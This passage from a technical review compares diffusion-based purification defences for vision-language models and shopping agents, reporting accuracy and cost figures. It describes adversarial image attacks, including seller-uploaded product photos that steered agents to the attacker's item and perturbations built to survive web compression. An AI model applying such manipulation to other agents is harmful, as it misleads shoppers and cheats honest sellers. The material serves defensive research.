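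An ImageNet classifier usually receives a small square picture of one main subject, at about the size the diffusion model was trained on. A screenshot is several times larger, and its text is legible only near full size. The details that determine the right action may fill only a few per cent of the screen.

Outsiders also supply much of what is on the screen. Han and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only a product thumbnail or profile photo and cannot change the page's code or the user's request. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, consider a seller who uploads a slightly altered photo of a real product to a trusted shop. Agents choosing among five products picked the one with the altered photo 83.7% of the time on average, compared with about 20% when it had the original photo. Restricting the agent to trusted sites would not prevent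 this, because the shop is honest.

### One element decides the answer

Lin and colleagues tested purifiers on two tasks that depend on small details, using an agent built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. In the first, the agent sees a shop page of 960 by 540 pixels with a product name in the search box. It has to pick the matching product from five cards below, each with a photo of 176 by 176 pixels. The second task uses TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The purifiers all use a public diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels.

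On the shop page, the answer depends almost entirely on the photo of the requested product. When Lin and colleagues blanked out that photo, accuracy fell to 21.0%, about chance level. When they blanked out the photo of a wrong product instead, accuracy was 93.5%.

The details that decide the answer are just as concentrated in text. An attack with a budget of 8/255 that could alter only the strokes of the letters changed the answer on 64% of 50 photographs. An attack on an equally large area without text succeeded on 5% of 21 photographs. The stroke attack had more computing time, but it still succeeded on 50% when the computing time was equal.

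The accuracy lost to purification comes mainly from the same regions. On untouched pages, purifying only the product photos lowered accuracy as much as purifying the whole page, while purifying everything else lowered it by 0.8 points. On TextVQA, purifying only the areas with text lowered accuracy as much as purifying the whole image. A purifier therefore cannot reduce its accuracy loss on untouched inputs by leaving the background alone.

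Text and screenshots are a harder case than the one Sclocchi and colleagues studied, in which evidence spread over a whole object still identifies its class even when noise damages each part. If noise damages a single digit in a price, there is no such evidence elsewhere in the image to identify it.

### Shrinking the image and cutting it into tiles

A diffusion model that works at 256 by 256 pixels cannot process a large image directly. The official version of Divide-and-Conquer, which adds more noise where the downstream model's attention is highest, shrinks the image to that size. A capital E that is 16 pixels tall in a 1,024-pixel-square photograph would shrink to 4 pixels, but its three bars and two gaps need at least 5 rows. The noise also averages out less over the smaller letter, as with the horse's ear earlier.

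The alternative is to cut the full-size image into overlapping 256×256-pixel squares, purify each one, and blend the edges. Lin and colleagues compared both approaches on 250 TextVQA questions. The table includes the rule for combining several purifications of an image (draws) into one result.

| Purifier | How draws become a result | Clean cost on TextVQA | Seconds per draw (shop page) |
|---|---|---|---|
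| Divide-and-Conquer, shrunken image, 4 network calls | vote of 8 | 35.7 points | 0.29 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, tiles, 200 calls | average score of 4 | 11.4 points | 45.57 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, tiles, 4 calls | average score of 4 | 10.8 points | 1.05 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, tiles, 4 calls | vote of 20 | 4.0 points | 1.05 |
| SSNI, tiles | vote of 10 | 2.8 points | 12.35 |
| DiffCAP, tiles | vote of 8 | −0.8 points | 0.57 |

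The main comparison, a loss of 35.7 points with shrinking against 4.0 with tiles, slightly overstates the effect of tiles because the tiled result also benefits from a larger vote. But a single draw with tiles lost 10.8 points on average, so resolution accounts for most of the gap. On 1,000 further questions, the shrunken version lost 41.5 points and the tiled version 5.9. On the shop pages, the losses were 16.5 points with shrinking and 3.0 with tiles.

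Tiles did not solve the problem for every model. When Lin and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model lost 58.8 points with the shrunken version of Divide-and-Conquer and about 26.5 with the tiled version. It lost only 2.1 points with SSNI and 0.1 with DiffCAP. Divide-and-Conquer probably adds its heaviest noise to the text, which likely explains the difference.

### Why voting helps with text

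The average score of four draws estimates how often a single purification leads to the right answer. A vote across draws is more accurate than a single purification when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose the model reads a blurred street number correctly in only 40% of draws because noise makes it unreadable in the rest, and it gives each of four wrong numbers in 15% of draws. A vote of twenty draws then picks the right number more than 80% of the time.

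Voting helps less with classifying animals, because a horse that loses its ears tends to become a donkey in repeated draws. Damage to letters is more random, so a digit may look like a 3 in one draw and a 6 in the next. Voting cannot help when the noise removes the text completely or the same wrong reading recurs, which may be why a vote of eight was not enough for the shrunken version.

The drawback is the extra computation. On a TextVQA photograph, one draw with four network calls took 1.41 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, so twenty draws in sequence take about 28 seconds. With 200 calls, a draw took 63.7 seconds and gave about the same accuracy.

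### Attacks that survive the web

Web shops usually shrink and compress the photos that sellers upload, which destroys many delicate perturbations. Lin and colleagues therefore also built attacks that survive random compression, rescaling, noise and blur. The attacker could change each colour value in the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change. Two people sorted the altered photos into product classes at least as accurately as the clean ones, so the right choice was still clear.

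In these grey-box attacks, the attacker has a copy of the agent's model but does not know about the purifier. Without a defence, at least one of the eight attacks made the agent pick the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages. The three attacks built to survive web processing succeeded on 37 pages.

Against those three, Divide-and-Conquer with tiles and four calls kept 85.0% accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 3.0 points. Lin and colleagues compared it with simple filters that lowered clean accuracy by no more than that: JPEG compression at quality 60, rounding colours to 3 bits, and adding weak noise without removing it. The best of these kept 40.0%. On 273 new pages, with all eight attacks, Divide-and-Conquer kept 83.2% and the best filter 44.0%. The gap was similar on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where Divide-and-Conquer kept 78.3% and the best filter 28.3%.

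The comparison favours the purifier in that the attacker had trained against compression, rescaling, noise and blur, which are close to what the filters do, but never against a diffusion model. JPEG's results on TextVQA show how much such training matters. At quality 20, JPEG kept 66.9% accuracy against attacks trained on qualities from 60 to 95, and 57.1% once Lin and colleagues added an attack trained on qualities down to 10. When they ran Seip and Hein's original attack on their shop pages, at the smaller budget of 8/255, JPEG and blur kept at least 95%. A purifier is worth its extra computation mainly against attackers who have prepared for ordinary image processing.

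### Why a fixed noise level beat an estimated one

Lin and colleagues also purified the shop pages with the same noise level everywhere. Accuracy under attack rose and then fell as the noise increased, as in the earlier CIFAR-10 sweeps, while accuracy on clean pages kept falling.

| Fixed noise level $t$ | $\sigma$ | Clean cost | Accuracy under grey-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.4 points | 27.1% |
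| 0.1 | 0.34 | 1.0 points | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 15.5 points | 81.7% |

SSNI instead estimates a noise level for each tile. It kept 56.7% accuracy under attack, while a fixed level of 0.175 kept 75.0% with the same clean accuracy. The fixed level's lead was 18.3 points on these 60 pages and 17.9 on the 273 new ones.

SSNI relies on the diffusion model's score, which should be large where an image looks unnatural. In the toy example from earlier, fine detail has a spread of 0.05 and overall brightness a spread of 0.5. If an attacker shifts either one by 0.3, the score's size is the shift divided by $s^2+\sigma^2$, where $s$ is the spread and $\sigma$ is the noise level. At $\sigma=0.1$ that gives 24 for the detail and about 1.2 for the brightness. A smooth change in lighting therefore produces a score about twenty times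 smaller than a change in texture of the same size.

When Lin and colleagues added smooth perturbations to a product photo on the page, SSNI's estimated noise level for the photo rose from 0.0785 by only 0.0008, about 1%. That level corresponds to $\sigma\approx0.27$, while the attack could shift colour values by up to 0.5 on the same scale.

A fixed noise level of 0.048, SSNI's average over the attacked pages, kept only 33.3%, so SSNI's estimator still did put more noise where it was needed. SSNI also came close to Divide-and-Conquer on TextVQA at the small budget of 8/255, with 84.7% against 87.6%.

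Targeting the extra noise at one region added little in Divide-and-Conquer. The purifier kept 87.5% accuracy against all eight attacks with extra noise in the high-attention area and 84.2% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding extra noise over the whole page lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 more points and did not improve robustness.

DiffCAP did worst on the shop pages, keeping 30.0%. Its embedding-based stopping rule stopped adding noise far too early. Four other versions of the rule, with different thresholds and image encoders, kept at most 35.0%. DiffCAP adds very little noise, which probably explains both why it barely lowers performance on clean inputs with text and why it protects weakly here.

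### When the attacker knows the purifier

Lin and colleagues then let the attacker compute exact gradients through every denoising step on the page under attack. The table gives the worst result over all the attacks for each of 60 pages.

| Defence | Clean cost | Attacker does not know the defence | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise, 16 levels | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
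| Fixed noise level 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 calls | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Same, with more noise outside the high-attention area | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Divide-and-Conquer lost 30 points but still did far better than the filters, which scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Its worst-case 87.5% here covers all eight grey-box attacks, while the 85.0% reported earlier covers only three. Adding attacks should not raise the worst case, so the difference presumably comes from the random draws.

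The 57.5% is an upper limit, and the evidence that the attack ran long enough is mixed. Lin and colleagues tripled the number of steps and added a restart on 20 pages, which lowered accuracy from 97.5% to 95.0% for Divide-and-Conquer and from 95.0% to 80.0% for the fixed level. The 97.5% is far above 57.5%, so either these 20 pages were unusually easy or the check covered only part of the attack. The 80.8% in the last row is even less certain because they did not run the check on that version.

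The samples are small, so with 60 pages the 95% interval around 57.5% runs from 45% to 70%. SSNI and DiffCAP kept 30% and 10% in their adaptive tests, which used only 20 pages. Lin and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on TextVQA, so the effect on text of an attacker who knows the defense is unknown.

Both models are small, open, and from the same Qwen family. The agent also makes only one decision per test, whereas a real purchase takes several steps, and a later page might expose the mistake or show the agent another altered image.

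The shop pages may also overstate how well the purifiers work. The product photos come from ImageNet, the diffusion model's training set, so the prior fits these photos, which decide the answer, unusually well. Packaging, logos and studio photos on white backgrounds could be harder to purify.

### Other purifiers for vision-language models

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced DiffCAP in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* and tested it with LLaVA-1.5, an older model with 7 billion parameters. The table compares TextVQA with VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs. In the attack column, the attacker has a budget of 4/255 and does not know the defence. JPEG-DL is JPEG compression with trained settings.

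| Defence | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked | VQAv2, clean | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 0.0% | 74.5% | none |
| JPEG-DL | 34.6% | 21.1% | 68.8% | 0.01 s |
| DiffPure | 20.9% | 22.2% | 67.3% | 2.3 s |
| DiffCAP | 28.3% | 28.9% | 70.3% | 1.1 s |

With DiffPure, the model lost 44% of its accuracy on text but only 10% on general questions. With DiffCAP, it lost 24% on text and 6% on general questions. Fu and colleagues blame the loss on smoothing and distortion of fine visual features, which fits what happened to the letters in Lin and colleagues' tests. DiffCAP lowered TextVQA accuracy by 8.8 points in Fu and colleagues' tests but did not lower it in Lin and colleagues' later tests, probably because the later tests used tiles, a vote and a newer model.

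Fu and colleagues also tested DiffCAP against attackers who knew about it, and LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA fell only from 25.1% to 21.7%. But those attacks used BPDA, which had made DiffPure look much more robust than it was.

*Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defends a vision-language model without using a diffusion model. The method adds random noise to a copy of the image and records which parts of that copy the vision-language model attends to. It then uses the model's gradients to change the original image so that the attention matches. This takes about four times as long as running the vision-language model alone, while DiffPure takes about fifty times as long. Under an attack not designed to counter the defence, a general question-answering score rose from 28.9 to 52.5 with F3 and 61.6 with DiffPure. On clean images, F3's strongest setting lowered the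 score from 76.0 to 63.3.

Noise alone makes reading harder for some models. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) added mild Gaussian noise to test images. The text-reading score of InternVL2-8B fell from 71.9 to 66.8, while the score of a weaker model, MiniGPT-4, rose slightly. They then built DiffPure-VLM to stop altered images from making a model produce toxic text. They found that light purification turns the attack into something close to Gaussian noise, and they fine-tuned the vision-language model to tolerate that noise. With InternVL2, the share of toxic replies under attack fell from 70.6% to 33.4%.

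DiffPure-VLM therefore does not keep the downstream model frozen. *CoDefend* (2025) instead trains the diffusion denoiser on pairs of attacked and original images. DiffPure-VLM also shrinks every input to 256 by 256 pixels, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that resizing may introduce artefacts. This may matter little for preventing toxic replies, but in Lin and colleagues' tests the same shrinking reduced TextVQA accuracy by more than a third.
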